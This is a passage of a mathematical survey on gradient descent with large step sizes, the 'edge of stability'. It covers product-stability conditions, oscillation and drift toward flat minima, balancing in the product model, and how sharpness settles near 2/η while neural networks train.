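Other work explains the oscillation by subquadratic growth, meaning that the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, study convex functions of one parameter that are symmetric about their minimum and whose curvature falls steadily to zero with distance. They prove that above the threshold, gradient descent converges from almost all starting points to an oscillation between u and −u, where ηf′(u) = 2u. At the minimum, symmetry makes f‴ zero and falling curvature rules out a positive f⁗, so the product-stability is positive if f⁗ is negative. The assumption is much stronger than product-stability, but so is the conclusion, which covers distant starting points and every step size above the threshold.

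Ma and colleagues also looked for this shape in image classifiers. They trained three standard architectures with gradient descent until the loss stopped falling or fell only very slowly, then plotted the loss along the gradient direction. In all three, it grew more slowly than a quadratic. But these runs were already oscillating without diverging, and if an oscillation straddles a point where the curvature exceeds 2/η, the average curvature across it must be lower than at that point. The plots therefore confirm the mechanism in networks that trained successfully, but do not show that networks have this shape in general.

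Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, make a similar assumption about l in the loss l(xy). They require l to be convex and symmetric about zero, with slope at most 1 and l″(0) = 1, and near zero

l′(z)/z ≤ 1 − c|z|^β

for some c > 0 and β > 1. For a smooth loss with β = 2 this means that the fourth derivative is negative, so the product-stability is positive. With a larger β the fourth derivative can be zero, and then a higher derivative has to do the work.

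One of their examples is log cosh z, up to scaling and a constant. Its second, third and fourth derivatives at zero are 1, 0 and −2, so its product-stability is 2. For gradient descent on log cosh itself at η = 2.1, solving η·tanh(u) = 2u gives an amplitude of 0.389, and the approximate formula gives 0.387.

The Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear farther out, also meets their assumption, although its product-stability at the minimum is zero. Above the threshold, the error grows until it reaches the linear part, where the slope no longer increases. If the linear part starts at a distance of 1, the oscillation reaches at least that far, however slightly η exceeds 2. With log cosh, the amplitude rises gradually from zero as η increases past the threshold. Positive product-stability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a bounded oscillation.

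*Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) compares gradient descent on 20x² + y² and on tanh(20x² + y²). At η = 2/39, the iterates diverge on the quadratic, whose sharpness of 40 exceeds 2/η = 39, but stay bounded on the tanh version. The fourth derivative at the minimum doesn't distinguish the two functions along x. The third, fourth and fifth derivatives of tanh(20x²) are zero there, as they are for 20x², and only the sixth is different, being negative. Solving ηf′(x) = 2x for f(x) = tanh(20x²) gives an oscillation at about x = ±0.089.

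Binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two-class problems, shows why the third derivative belongs in the condition. For a target probability q, it is log(1 + eᶻ) − qz. Write σ for the predicted probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and v for σ(1 − σ). The second, third and fourth derivatives are v, v(1 − 2σ) and v(1 − 6v), so the product-stability is

3v²(1 − 2σ)² − v²(1 − 6v) = 2v²(1 − 3v).

Since v is at most 1/4, this is positive for every z, as Gan proved. At the minimum, σ equals q. For q = 0.5, the loss is symmetric and the fourth derivative is negative. For q = 0.9, the fourth derivative is positive, about 0.041, but the third-derivative term is larger, so the product-stability is still positive, at 0.012. The result needs q strictly between 0 and 1, because the loss has no finite minimum when q is 0 or 1.

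### The squared loss in the product model

The squared loss r²/2 has no derivatives beyond the second, so its product-stability as a function of the output is zero. However, gradient descent changes the parameters, and the output is not linear in them. Chen and Bruna worked out what this implies for the loss (g(x) − c)², where g is a model with one parameter and c is the target. At a point where g fits the target, the product-stability is

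16(g′)²[6(g″)² − g′g‴].

This quantity is zero when g is linear. It is positive for an exponential or tanh model where g′ is not zero. For the model sinh x with target 0, it is negative (−16) because sinh x grows faster than linearly in both directions.

For the running example (1 − xy)²/2, take the minimum (1, 1) and let t be the distance from it along the diagonal, so that x = y = 1 + t/√2. Then xy − 1 = √2t + t²/2, and the loss is

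t² + t³/√2 + t⁴/8.

Its second, third and fourth derivatives at t = 0 are 2, 3√2 and 3. The product-stability is

3 × 18 − 2 × 3 = 48,

so gradient descent can oscillate stably around (1, 1) when η is slightly above 1. No minimum on the curve xy = 1 is stable at such a step size, but losing every stable minimum does not make the iterates diverge.

The oscillation has a closed form. On the diagonal the update is x → x − η(x³ − x). Adding and subtracting the equations for the two points shows that their product is 1/η and the square of their sum is 1 + 3/η. The points are therefore

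x = y = ½[√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η)].

At η = 1.05 they are 1.091 and 0.873. The output alternates between 1.19 and 0.76, and the loss between 0.018 and 0.028.

The derivative of two combined steps on this oscillation is 9 − 2(1 + η)², which lies between −1 and 1 for η between 1 and √5 − 1, or about 1.236. Iterates that start away from the diagonal can join the oscillation, because the steps keep shrinking the imbalance between x and y. Chen and Bruna proved convergence to it for η between 1 and about 1.121, provided x and y stay positive. In their matrix factorisation experiments, the period-two oscillation became a four-point cycle at a scaled step size of about 1.23, close to the calculated limit. Above 1.28 the behaviour was mostly chaotic.

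Zhang and Karbasi (2024), in *Criteria and Bias of Parameterized Linear Regression under Edge of Stability Regime*, make the same point about a larger model. They fit one example with a squared loss, writing each regression weight as a difference of two squared parameters. Gradient descent can oscillate with sharpness above 2/η and still converge when the target is non-zero and there are at least two input features, all non-zero and not all equal. Earlier theory for related models had required a subquadratic loss. They see their result as complementing that theory, because squaring the parameters gives the training loss a non-zero third derivative.

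They report that with one feature, gradient descent instead diverges when they raise the step size. But if one of the two squared parameters is negligible, the one-feature model reduces to the diagonal case above, where a step size slightly over the threshold makes the iterates oscillate within bounds. Whether such a run diverges or stays bounded without converging therefore depends on how far the step size exceeds the threshold.

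### Many parameters

With several parameters, the iterates oscillate along v, the Hessian eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Mulayoff and Stich show that this oscillation can be stable even when the one-parameter condition fails along v, although Chen and Bruna had suggested that the condition is necessary.

Let the Hessian at the minimum have eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ. Write Tᵢ for the third derivative of the loss taken twice along v and once along vᵢ, and Q for the fourth derivative along v. Mulayoff and Stich prove that, just above the threshold, a stable period-two oscillation exists near the minimum if and only if

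3 Σᵢ Tᵢ²/λᵢ > Q.

The theorem requires all the λᵢ to be positive and the largest to be unique. With one parameter, it reduces to the product-stability condition divided by f″.

The extra terms arise because an oscillation along v also moves the parameters in other directions. An oscillation of amplitude A adds an average slope of TᵢA²/2 along vᵢ. Since the curvature along vᵢ is λᵢ, this slope shifts the parameters by −TᵢA²/(2λᵢ), which lowers the curvature along v by Tᵢ²A²/(2λᵢ). Each such term makes the full condition easier to satisfy. The condition along v alone includes only one of these terms, so it is sufficient but not necessary.

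Mulayoff and Stich's example is

x₁²/2 + x₂²/10 + βx₁²x₂ + x₁⁴/10.

At the origin, the sharpest direction is x₁, with curvature 1. The third derivative along x₁ is zero and the fourth is 2.4, so the one-parameter condition predicts divergence above η = 2 for every β. The exact condition also accounts for x₂, where the curvature is 0.2 and the third derivative taken twice along x₁ and once along x₂ is 2β. Under this condition, the iterates settle into an oscillation when 60β² > 2.4, or |β| > 0.2. In the paper's simulations, gradient descent settled into an oscillation when |β| was above 0.2 and diverged when it was below.

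Minimising over x₂ gives the same boundary. For a given x₁, the loss is smallest at x₂ = −5βx₁², where it equals

x₁²/2 + (0.1 − 2.5β²)x₁⁴.

The coefficient of x₁⁴ changes sign at |β| = 0.2. The function is shaped like x²/2 + x⁴/4 below that value and like x²/2 − x⁴/4 above it.

On a zero-loss set, some of the λᵢ are zero, so the theorem does not apply. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends it to a smooth set of minima by leaving the zero eigenvalues out of the sum. The condition then describes motion across the set. In the earlier paper on product-stability, Gan evaluated this version on a small tanh network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found large positive values while the sharpness hovered around 2/η. The sign fits the theory, but the size is hard to interpret because the sum divides by the eigenvalues. A network's Hessian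 usually has many eigenvalues close to zero, so the result depends on which ones are treated as zero.

For a loss l(xy) with its minimum at xy = 1, the left side of the condition minus the right side comes to

(s²/l″) × (product-stability of l) + 24l‴ + 96l″/s².

At very unbalanced minima, s is large and the product-stability of l determines the sign. For the squared loss, only the last term, 96/s², remains. It is positive at every minimum but becomes tiny as the imbalance grows, so almost nothing limits the oscillation across the curve at very unbalanced minima. The output error oscillates with an amplitude of about s²√(δ/32), where δ = ηs − 2. If ηs exceeds 2 by 0.1%, the amplitude is about 0.03 at the balanced minimum, where s = 2. At a minimum with s = 20, the formula gives more than 3, far outside the region where the expansion holds.

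The loss has zero curvature along the zero-loss set, so moving along the set doesn't build up an opposing gradient to cancel the average slope that the oscillation creates there. The parameters keep moving along the set as long as the oscillation lasts, rather than settling after a small shift.

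## How does oscillation move gradient descent along the zero-loss set?

In the product model, drift along the zero-loss set changes the imbalance x² − y², which each step multiplies by 1 − η²l′(xy)². If the slope l′ does not decay to zero, the imbalance shrinks towards zero and the iterates approach the flattest minima. If the oscillation stops, the imbalance stays at the value it has reached. The final sharpness therefore depends on what ends the oscillation, which differs between losses.

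### A loss whose oscillation never ends

Taking the square root of the running example's loss gives |1 − xy|/√2. Its slope with respect to xy is 1/√2 on one side of the curve and −1/√2 on the other, however small the error. Every step therefore multiplies the imbalance by exactly

1 − η²/2.

At η = 0.1 the factor is 0.995, so the imbalance halves about every 138 steps. One step from (2, 0.25) removes more of the imbalance (0.5%) than the entire run on the squared loss did from the same point with the same step size (0.38%).

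The error xy − 1 cannot settle at zero, because each step changes it by about η(x² + y²)/√2 even right next to the curve. The iterates keep jumping across the curve, and the sizes of two consecutive errors on opposite sides add up to about this amount, which is about 0.14 near (1, 1) at η = 0.1. Gradient descent on this loss ends up near the flattest minima but never reaches zero loss, unless the step size shrinks or an iterate lands exactly on the curve.

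Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, proved a general version. They study gradient descent on √L and normalised gradient descent on L, where L is a smooth loss with a manifold of zero-loss points. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so every step has length η.

Both algorithms first follow gradient flow for about 1/η steps, until they are within a distance of order η from the manifold. Then they oscillate across it and drift along it for about η⁻² steps. Let one unit of time t stand for η⁻² steps, let λ be the sharpness of L, and let ∇ᵀ again be the part of the gradient along the manifold. As η goes to zero, the drift follows

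dX/dt = −(1/8) ∇ᵀλ(X) for gradient descent on √L,

dX/dt = −(1/4) ∇ᵀ log λ(X) for normalised gradient descent.

On the curve xy = 1, the imbalance decays like e^(−t/2) under the flow for √L, which matches the factor 1 − η²/2 per step. For normalised gradient descent, the exact factor is 1 − η²/(x² + y²), so it drifts more slowly at sharp minima.

Both flows lower the largest Hessian eigenvalue, whereas the drift caused by label noise lowers the sum of all of them. Label noise pushes the iterates in every direction that changes the outputs, but the oscillation lines up with the sharpest direction. To see why, suppose normalised gradient descent on a quadratic alternates along the top eigenvector, at distances cη and (1 − c)η from the minimum. Consider a small error along another eigenvector whose eigenvalue is ρ times the largest. Two steps multiply this error by

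1 − ρ(1 − ρ)/(c(1 − c)).

For an even oscillation, with c = ½, this factor equals (1 − 2ρ)², which is below 1 for every ρ between 0 and 1. But if c is close to 0 or 1, the factor can fall below −1, and the components along the other directions then grow.

Such lopsided oscillations are the main obstacle in the proof. To rule them out, Arora and colleagues assume that the oscillation is not too lopsided at the start of the drift, and they add random noise of size η¹⁰⁰ every η^(−0.1) steps. In their experiments, the predictions held without the noise. They also assume that the curvature is positive in every direction that leaves the manifold and that the largest eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next one.

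### Oscillation across the set, descent along it

With an ordinary smooth loss, the oscillation can grow, persist or die out, and its size sets the speed of the drift. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (MacDonald, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes the oscillation and the drift together. The analysis covers a squared loss on a model with one output and one training example, so only one direction leads away from the zero-loss set.

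Write each iterate as the nearest zero-loss point p plus a signed distance u along the perpendicular at p. A Taylor expansion gives the gradient at distance u. Its leading part, λ(p)u, points across the set. The next term, of order u², has a component along the set equal to (u²/2)∇ᵀλ(p), because the third derivatives of the loss describe how the curvature changes from place to place. One step therefore moves the nearest point to

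p − (ηu²/2) ∇ᵀλ(p),

up to smaller terms. This is a step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with step size ηu²/2. A suitable change of coordinates turns the motion across the set into

u → (1 − ηλ(p))u + u³.

Above the stability threshold, the linear term makes u alternate in sign and grow, while the cubic term limits its growth. The change of coordinates requires positive product-stability across the set.

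The outcome depends on how the step size η compares with 2/λ*, where λ* is the lowest sharpness on the zero-loss set. The results hold for runs that start off this set but close to its flattest point.

| Step size | Where the run ends | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| η < 2/λ* | at a minimum with sharpness below 2/η, but generally not the flattest | exponential, once the sharpness has dropped below 2/η |
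| η = 2/λ* | at the flattest minimum | distance proportional to 1/√k after k steps |
| η slightly above 2/λ* | in a period-two oscillation around the flattest minimum, with amplitude proportional to √(ηλ* − 2) | exponential, at a rate proportional to ηλ* − 2 |

When the step size η is below 2/λ*, a run that starts at too sharp a point oscillates until the sharpness falls below 2/η. After that, u² shrinks exponentially, so the remaining drift is finite and stops short of the flattest point. When η = 2/λ*, u² shrinks only like 1/k, and the sum of 1/k grows without limit, so the drift can reach the flattest point.

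In the product model λ* is 2, so the boundary is at η = 1. Expanding the updates at this step size gives an imbalance of about √(2/k) and an output error of about 1/√(2k) after k steps. After 10,000 steps these are still about 0.014 and 0.007, so gradient descent with η exactly 1 approaches the flattest minimum very slowly.

The theory also assumes that the output's gradient does not vanish on the zero-loss set, that the line perpendicular to the set at its flattest point is invariant under gradient descent, and that the sharpness is strongly convex along the set near that point. MacDonald and colleagues prove that a product of any number of scalar weights satisfies all three assumptions. In the two-parameter case, the invariant line is the diagonal x = y.

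*Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) extends the results to several outputs and any number of training examples, and fixes a flawed proof in the earlier paper. With more examples, more directions lead away from the zero-loss set. Near the threshold, gradient descent oscillates only along the sharpest of these directions, and errors along the others shrink exponentially, so the same three outcomes follow.

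The extension also allows a manifold of equally flat minima, which is necessary to cover matrix factorisation. Suppose two 2 × 2 weight matrices have to multiply to a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The parameter space has eight dimensions, the zero-loss set has four, and the set of flattest minima has two. At a flattest minimum, each matrix contributes a factor of 2 to the entry 4. But they can split the entry 1 as 1 × 1 or as 1.9 × 0.53, and the sharpness is 8 either way. Lowering the sharpness therefore balances only the largest component of the solution and leaves the smaller one free within limits.

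These results are still local. MacDonald and Vidal do not think the results explain how sharpness behaves in networks that have not reached zero loss, except at the very end of training.

### How far below 2/η the sharpness ends

At small step sizes, the threshold 2/η is far above the lowest sharpness on the zero-loss set, so the oscillation ends long before the iterates reach the flattest point. Gan calculated where the oscillation ends for losses of the form l(xy) with positive product-stability α. Gradient descent starts close to a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η and goes through three phases.

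1. The output xy approaches the period-two oscillation that belongs to the current value of s = x² + y², while s hardly changes.
2. The slopes at the two ends of the oscillation have opposite signs, so every pair of steps multiplies s by about 1 + 2η²l′(xₖyₖ)l′(xₖ₊₁yₖ₊₁), which is less than 1. As s falls, the oscillation narrows.
3. The sharpness drops just below 2/η, and the iterates converge.

The final sharpness is

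2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/α + O(η^(5/3)),

with l″ and α taken at the minimum.

A rough calculation shows where the correction comes from. Let δ = ηl″s − 2 be the excess over the threshold and V the squared amplitude of the oscillation. The two-step expansion behind product-stability gives the change in V per step, and the imbalance identity gives the change in δ:

change in V ≈ 2V(δ − αV/(3l″²)),

change in δ ≈ −2η²l″²V.

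Dividing the first equation by the second gives a linear equation for V as a function of δ. As δ falls, its solutions approach the line

V = (3l″²/α)(δ + 3η²l″⁴/α).

The amplitude is still positive at δ = 0 and reaches zero only at δ = −3η²l″⁴/α. The oscillation takes time to die out after the sharpness crosses the threshold, and the sharpness keeps falling until it does. Dividing 2 + δ by η gives Gan's formula.

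For log cosh, l″ is 1 and α is 2. At η = 0.1, the threshold is 20 and the correction is 3 × 0.1/2 = 0.15, so the predicted final sharpness is 19.85. During the second phase, the excess δ falls by a factor of e about every 33 steps. For binary cross-entropy with target probability 0.5, the correction at the same step size is 0.0375.

The bias towards flatness is weak in this setting. With log cosh, the minima lie where xy = 0 and their sharpness can be as low as zero, but gradient descent stops at almost the highest stable sharpness.

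The formula requires a small step size and a starting point some way above the threshold. In the rough calculation, the influence of the starting point fades like exp(−α(δ₀ − δ)/(3η²l″⁴)), where δ₀ is the initial excess, so it disappears only if δ₀ is large compared with η²l″⁴/α. When Gan ran gradient descent on ((xy)² − 1)² from a point very close to the threshold, the final sharpness did not match the prediction.

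### Why the squared loss can overshoot

For (1 − xy)²/2, the product-stability of l is zero, so almost nothing limits the oscillation at unbalanced minima. Setting α = 0 and l″ = 1 in the equations above gives

V = V₀ + (δ₀² − δ²)/(2η²),

where V₀ is the initial squared amplitude. The oscillation grows until the sharpness crosses 2/η, and is at its widest there. It shrinks back to its original size only at δ = −δ₀. To a first approximation, the sharpness therefore ends as far below 2/η as it began above it.

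Iterating the updates from (5, 0.22) at η = 0.1 shows this overshoot. Initially x² + y² is 25.05, above the threshold of 20. The error xy − 1 starts at 0.1, alternates in sign and reaches a size of 4.1 after 11 steps, then almost vanishes within a few more. By then the imbalance has fallen from 24.95 to 12.68, and the final sharpness is 12.84. The approximation gives a final sharpness of 15, which is too high because the oscillation becomes wide enough for the neglected terms to matter. Gradient flow from the same point would end at a sharpness of 25.03.

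Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, call this loss of imbalance balancing. For a target of 1, they prove that gradient descent converges from almost every starting point if

η ≤ min{4/(x₀² + y₀² + 4), 1/3}.

Near a very unbalanced minimum, the sharpness is about x₀² + y₀², so this allows step sizes up to almost 4/sharpness, twice the stability limit. The run first leaves the neighbourhood of the sharp minimum, during which x² + y² falls at every step or every other step, and then converges to a flatter one. At the limit x² + y² is at most 2/η, and therefore

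(x − y)² ≤ 2/η − 2.

The theorem also covers vectors x and y with inner product 1. In one experiment, x and y had ten entries each and started with lengths 18 and 0.09. The step size was about 0.0122, the largest the theorem allows. The distance between the vectors fell from 17.9986 to 0.0154, far below the theorem's upper bound of 12.7. The bound follows from stability at the endpoint alone, so it does not account for the overshoot.

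### Speed against flatness

Balancing also happens at step sizes below the threshold, where the error shrinks from the start. The reduction in imbalance then depends on the sum of the squared errors over all steps, which is larger when the error lasts longer. At ηs = 1, where s is the sharpness, the error is almost gone after one step, so the sum is about the square of the initial error. At ηs = 1.9, each step keeps 90% of the error and the sum is 5.3 times as large, so the logarithm of the imbalance falls 5.3 times as far for the same η.

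Beneventano and Woodworth describe this as a trade-off between convergence speed and the flatness of the solution. Losing imbalance early can also slow convergence. The error shrinks slowly near the saddle at the origin, so the smallest value of x² + y² along the run limits the speed. Since x² + y² is never smaller than the absolute imbalance, a run with little imbalance left can come closer to the saddle and take longer to leave.

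They prove that gradient descent converges exponentially when η is below both 1/(2|x₀y₀ − 1|) and 2/√((x₀² + y₀²)² + 4). Under these conditions, the imbalance shrinks but never reaches zero. In their simulations, the imbalance hardly changed when η(x₀² + y₀²) was small and fell substantially when it was large. Runs that lost more imbalance generally took longer to converge.

The trade-off does not hold for every pair of runs. In the run from (5, 0.22), balancing lowers ηs from 2.5 to 1.28. Each step near the final minimum leaves only 28% of the error, whereas at the initial sharpness the error would have grown. Losing imbalance speeds up the final convergence when ηs is above 1 and slows it down only when ηs is below 1.

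### Losses that grow quickly away from the minimum

Product-stability describes the loss near its minimum, but a run that starts far away also depends on the loss elsewhere. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measures how fast the loss grows by its degree of regularity, the smallest power n for which |l(z)| is at most a constant times |z|ⁿ when |z| is large. Despite the name, a low degree counts as good regularity. The squared loss has degree 2, and the Huber loss, which is linear far from its minimum, has degree 1.

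They compare two families of losses, up to constant factors:

- (log(1 + e^(z−1)) + log(1 + e^(1−z)))ᵃ with 0 < a ≤ 1, which has degree a
- (1 − zᵇ)² with b odd, which has degree 2b

The constants make the sharpness at every minimum x² + y², so that the losses differ only away from the curve xy = 1.

The result for the first family assumes an initial product x₀y₀ between 1 and a bound above 3, a large initial x₀² + y₀², and a step size η = C/(x₀² + y₀²) with C between about 2.6 and 4. The final sharpness is then at most 2/η and within order η of it, up to logarithmic factors. Balancing follows because the run starts near a minimum with sharpness C/η and ends near one with sharpness 2/η, which is a substantial drop, about half when C = 4.

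For the second family with b ≥ 3, both effects can disappear. If x₀y₀ exceeds 2^(1/(b−1)) and the step size is large relative to the curvature at the start, the final sharpness is at most 1/η, half the stability limit. The squared difference (x − y)² also cannot fall much below its initial value, and the possible reduction shrinks as b grows. The threshold for x₀y₀ falls from about 1.41 at b = 3 toward 1 as b grows, so these theorems cover more starting points when the loss grows faster.

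One of their starting points, (6, 1) with b = 3, shows why. The loss is so steep there that they scale the step size η down to about 0.00008, which puts 2/η near 24,000. But a minimum with the initial imbalance of 35 has a sharpness of only about 35. The step size is large for the steep region but far too small to cause oscillation near the curve, so gradient descent approaches the curve from one side.

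Gan proves that the same losses have positive product-stability at their minima, so runs that start close to the curve and slightly above the threshold still end near 2/η. The two results concern different starting points. Positive product-stability governs an oscillation near the minimum, but when a run starts far away, the fast growth of the loss there can prevent that oscillation from starting.

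The squared loss has b = 1, which lies between the ranges covered by the two sets of theorems. Wang and colleagues ran gradient descent on it from three starting points with x₀ = 10, and the sharpness did not rise to 2/η and stay there in any of the runs.

The degree alone also does not determine whether the sharpness ends near 2/η. Adding three narrow bumps to a loss of degree 1, away from its minimum, stopped the sharpness from ending near 2/η, even though the bumps changed neither the loss's growth at large |z| nor its shape at the minimum.

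They also tested the idea in neural networks by changing the loss and the activation function. As the theory suggests, the near-threshold sharpness and the balancing depended on these choices, and both could disappear when the combination of loss and activation grew faster. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs of each unit to a standard mean and variance, restored the effects. This fits the theory, because the rescaling keeps a unit's output bounded with high probability, however large the weights are. But changing the activation function or adding batch normalisation changes the whole loss landscape, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of growth.

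### Chaotic endpoints at the largest steps

The run that reduced a distance of 17.9986 to 0.0154 started close to the boundary of the convergence region. At that step size, lengthening the longer vector from 18 to about 18.11 would have put the starting point on the boundary. Liang and Montúfar proved that almost identical starting points near this boundary can end at very different sharpnesses, here anything up to 164. A single run that balances almost perfectly at such a step size is therefore weak evidence about other runs.

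This happens because the update folds the parameter space. On the diagonal x = y, for instance, one step maps x to x − η(x³ − x), and this cubic can send three different points to the same place. Repeated folding brings distant points together and separates nearby ones. Liang and Montúfar show that the number of distinguishable trajectories over k steps grows at least as fast as 3ᵏ, and that gradient descent has periodic orbits of every length. Some starting points near the boundary lead to the saddle at the origin.

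With the plain squared loss, the boundary of the convergence region is smooth. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters makes the boundary a fractal, and Liang and Montúfar estimate the dimension of the curve that describes its shape at 1.249. Near such a boundary, whether a run converges is unpredictable. With the penalty, gradient descent converges either to the global minimum nearest its starting point or to the one farthest away, and at the critical step size an arbitrarily small change in the starting point can switch between them. Liang and Montúfar also observed chaotic behaviour in deep ReLU networks trained on real data.

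## Where does sharpness settle while a neural network is training?

At zero loss, oscillation can only lower the sharpness. But while a network is still fitting its data, following the gradient of the loss usually raises it. These two effects balance when the sharpness is close to 2/η in full-batch gradient descent, and at a lower value with minibatches.

### Sharpness in full-batch training

Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness while training many networks with full-batch gradient descent. They trained eleven fully connected and convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using both the squared loss and cross-entropy for each. They also trained three standard image classifiers on all of CIFAR-10, a transformer on text, and deep linear networks on Gaussian data.

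As long as the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, which is called progressive sharpening. For many of the networks, gradient descent followed gradient flow closely during this phase, so the step size hardly affected the path. Even the product model sharpens a little. Under gradient flow from (2, 0.25), its largest Hessian eigenvalue rises from 4 to 4.416.

In VGG, a convolutional image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 under a close numerical approximation of gradient flow. Gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to keep the sharpness below the stability threshold throughout training. With η = 0.16, training finished in 329 steps, although the threshold at that step size is only 12.5.

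When the sharpness crossed 2/η, the iterates began to oscillate along the top Hessian eigenvector with growing amplitude, and the loss spiked. Then the oscillation stopped growing, and for the rest of training the sharpness hovered near 2/η while the loss fell unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability. The sharpness exceeded 2/η by a tiny amount with the squared loss and by somewhat more with cross-entropy.

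Training still tends to increase the sharpness after reaching the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues trained one network at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off near 300. With momentum β, it levelled off at 2(1 + β)/η, so full-batch training reaches the upper limit that Bolte and colleagues proved for convergent runs.

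Progressive sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually dropped at the end of training, because the second derivative of the loss shrinks as predictions become more confident. Regis and Chewi still listed the cause of progressive sharpening as unexplained in 2026.

### How oscillation holds the sharpness at 2/η

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the plateau by expanding the loss to third order around a point where the sharpness S equals 2/η. The top Hessian eigenvector at this point is u. They described the later iterates by their displacement x from this point along u and the amount y by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

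Along u the loss is close to a parabola with curvature 2/η + y. One step therefore changes x to x − η(2/η + y)x, that is,

x → −(1 + ηy)x.

The oscillation grows when y is positive and shrinks when y is negative.

Two things change y. A step along −∇L changes the sharpness by ηa, where a = −∇L·∇S. Progressive sharpening means that a is positive. As it does near the zero-loss set, the oscillation also adds a term (x²/2)∇S to the gradient. Each step thus moves the parameters by an extra −(ηx²/2)∇S, which lowers the sharpness by ηbx²/2, where b = ‖∇S‖². Adding the two effects gives

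y → y + η(a − bx²/2).

These equations assume that a and b are constant, that ∇S is perpendicular to u, and that the loss has no curvature along ∇L or ∇S.

The loss (c + z)x²/2 − az, with parameters x and z, produces exactly these equations when b = 1 and y = c + z − 2/η. This loss is a valley whose floor slopes down towards the narrow end. Gradient descent moves down the floor until the walls are too steep for its step size. It then bounces between the walls, which pushes it back towards the wide end.

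At equilibrium,

y = 0 and x² = 2a/b.

The sharpness at equilibrium is 2/η whatever the values of a and b, provided a is positive. Stronger progressive sharpening only makes the oscillation wider. The averages are the same if the run cycles around the equilibrium instead of staying at it. For x to neither diverge nor shrink to zero, its growth and shrinkage must cancel over time, so log(1 + ηy) averages zero and y averages roughly zero. For y to stay bounded, x² must average 2a/b.

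A run that reaches the threshold with a very small oscillation goes through cycles. The sharpness rises above 2/η, the oscillation grows until it drives the sharpness below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and the sharpness starts rising again. A small cycle takes about 4.4/(η√a) steps. Damian and colleagues note that in continuous time the equations are equivalent to a predator–prey model, in which the cycles repeat forever at the same size.

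In the paper's network experiments, the cycles died out after a few rounds and |x| settled near √(2a/b). The two equations alone would instead make the cycles grow very slowly, because their steps are discrete. The full equations also include the curvature along ∇S, which shrinks earlier displacements at each step and can damp the cycles.

Gradient descent keeps lowering the loss in the other directions. Damian and colleagues compare it with projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along u. They prove that gradient descent stays close to this constrained path and that its loss is higher by about x²/η. The loss on the constrained path falls steadily, so changes in x account for the spikes.

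The proof covers on the order of 1/(η√a) steps, about the length of one cycle, so it does not guarantee that the balance lasts for the rest of training. It also requires that a be positive and that only one eigenvalue be close to the threshold.

In experiments covering longer periods, Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer on sentences. The full equations closely predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path, while gradient flow moved steadily away from gradient descent. In some other runs, especially with logistic loss, the fourth derivative was too large for a third-order expansion, so they had to generalise the equations.

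### As the loss approaches zero

At an interpolating minimum ∇L is zero, so a is zero too. The second equation becomes y → y − ηbx²/2, and the sharpness can only fall. The loss is constant along the valley floor, so nothing pushes the iterates back towards sharper regions.

When a is zero and y changes slowly, bx²/2 + y² stays constant, so a run that starts above the threshold overshoots it, as the product model does with the squared loss.

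If a run has been at the edge for a long time, its sharpness can end much closer to 2/η, depending on how quickly a vanishes. If a dropped to zero all at once, the oscillation left over from the equilibrium would lower the sharpness by √a. If a instead falls by a small fraction γ per step, x² must fall at the same rate to stay at 2a/b. |x| must then shrink by a fraction γ/2 per step, which requires ηy = −γ/2. This puts the sharpness below 2/η by a fraction γ/4, or 0.25% if a falls by 1% per step.

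In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) also point out that the sharpness of neural networks ends just below 2/η, while it often ends further below for matrix factorisation and other well-understood models that converge despite a large sharpness. They constructed a simple function on which gradient descent behaves as it does on neural networks, and proved that the final sharpness is close to 2/η for a large local region of starting points.

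### The average path

Once several eigenvalues have reached 2/η, as usually happens, gradient descent oscillates in several directions at once and its exact path is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore model the average of the iterates over short stretches of training. With one oscillating direction, the term proportional to x averages to zero because x alternates in sign, but the term proportional to x² remains. The average position follows

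dθ/dt = −∇L − (V/2)∇S,

where V is the mean of x². They find V by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η, which gives V = 2a/b, the same value as at the equilibrium of self-stabilisation. Substituting this value removes the component of ∇L along ∇S. The resulting path is the central flow.

When the iterates oscillate along several directions, a covariance matrix replaces V, and the flow stops each Hessian eigenvalue from rising past 2/η. When all the eigenvalues are below 2/η, the flow reduces to gradient flow.

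The loss along the central flow never rises, because the remaining part of the gradient still points downhill. The actual training loss is this smooth loss plus a contribution from the oscillation, so it can rise for a while even as the average position moves to lower loss.

In one test, Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained a vision transformer, another kind of image classifier, on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps, and the second eigenvalue reached it after about 3,600. The central flow stayed close to gradient descent while gradient flow moved far away, and the formula for V matched the measured size of the oscillation. They found the predictions similarly accurate for a range of other networks.

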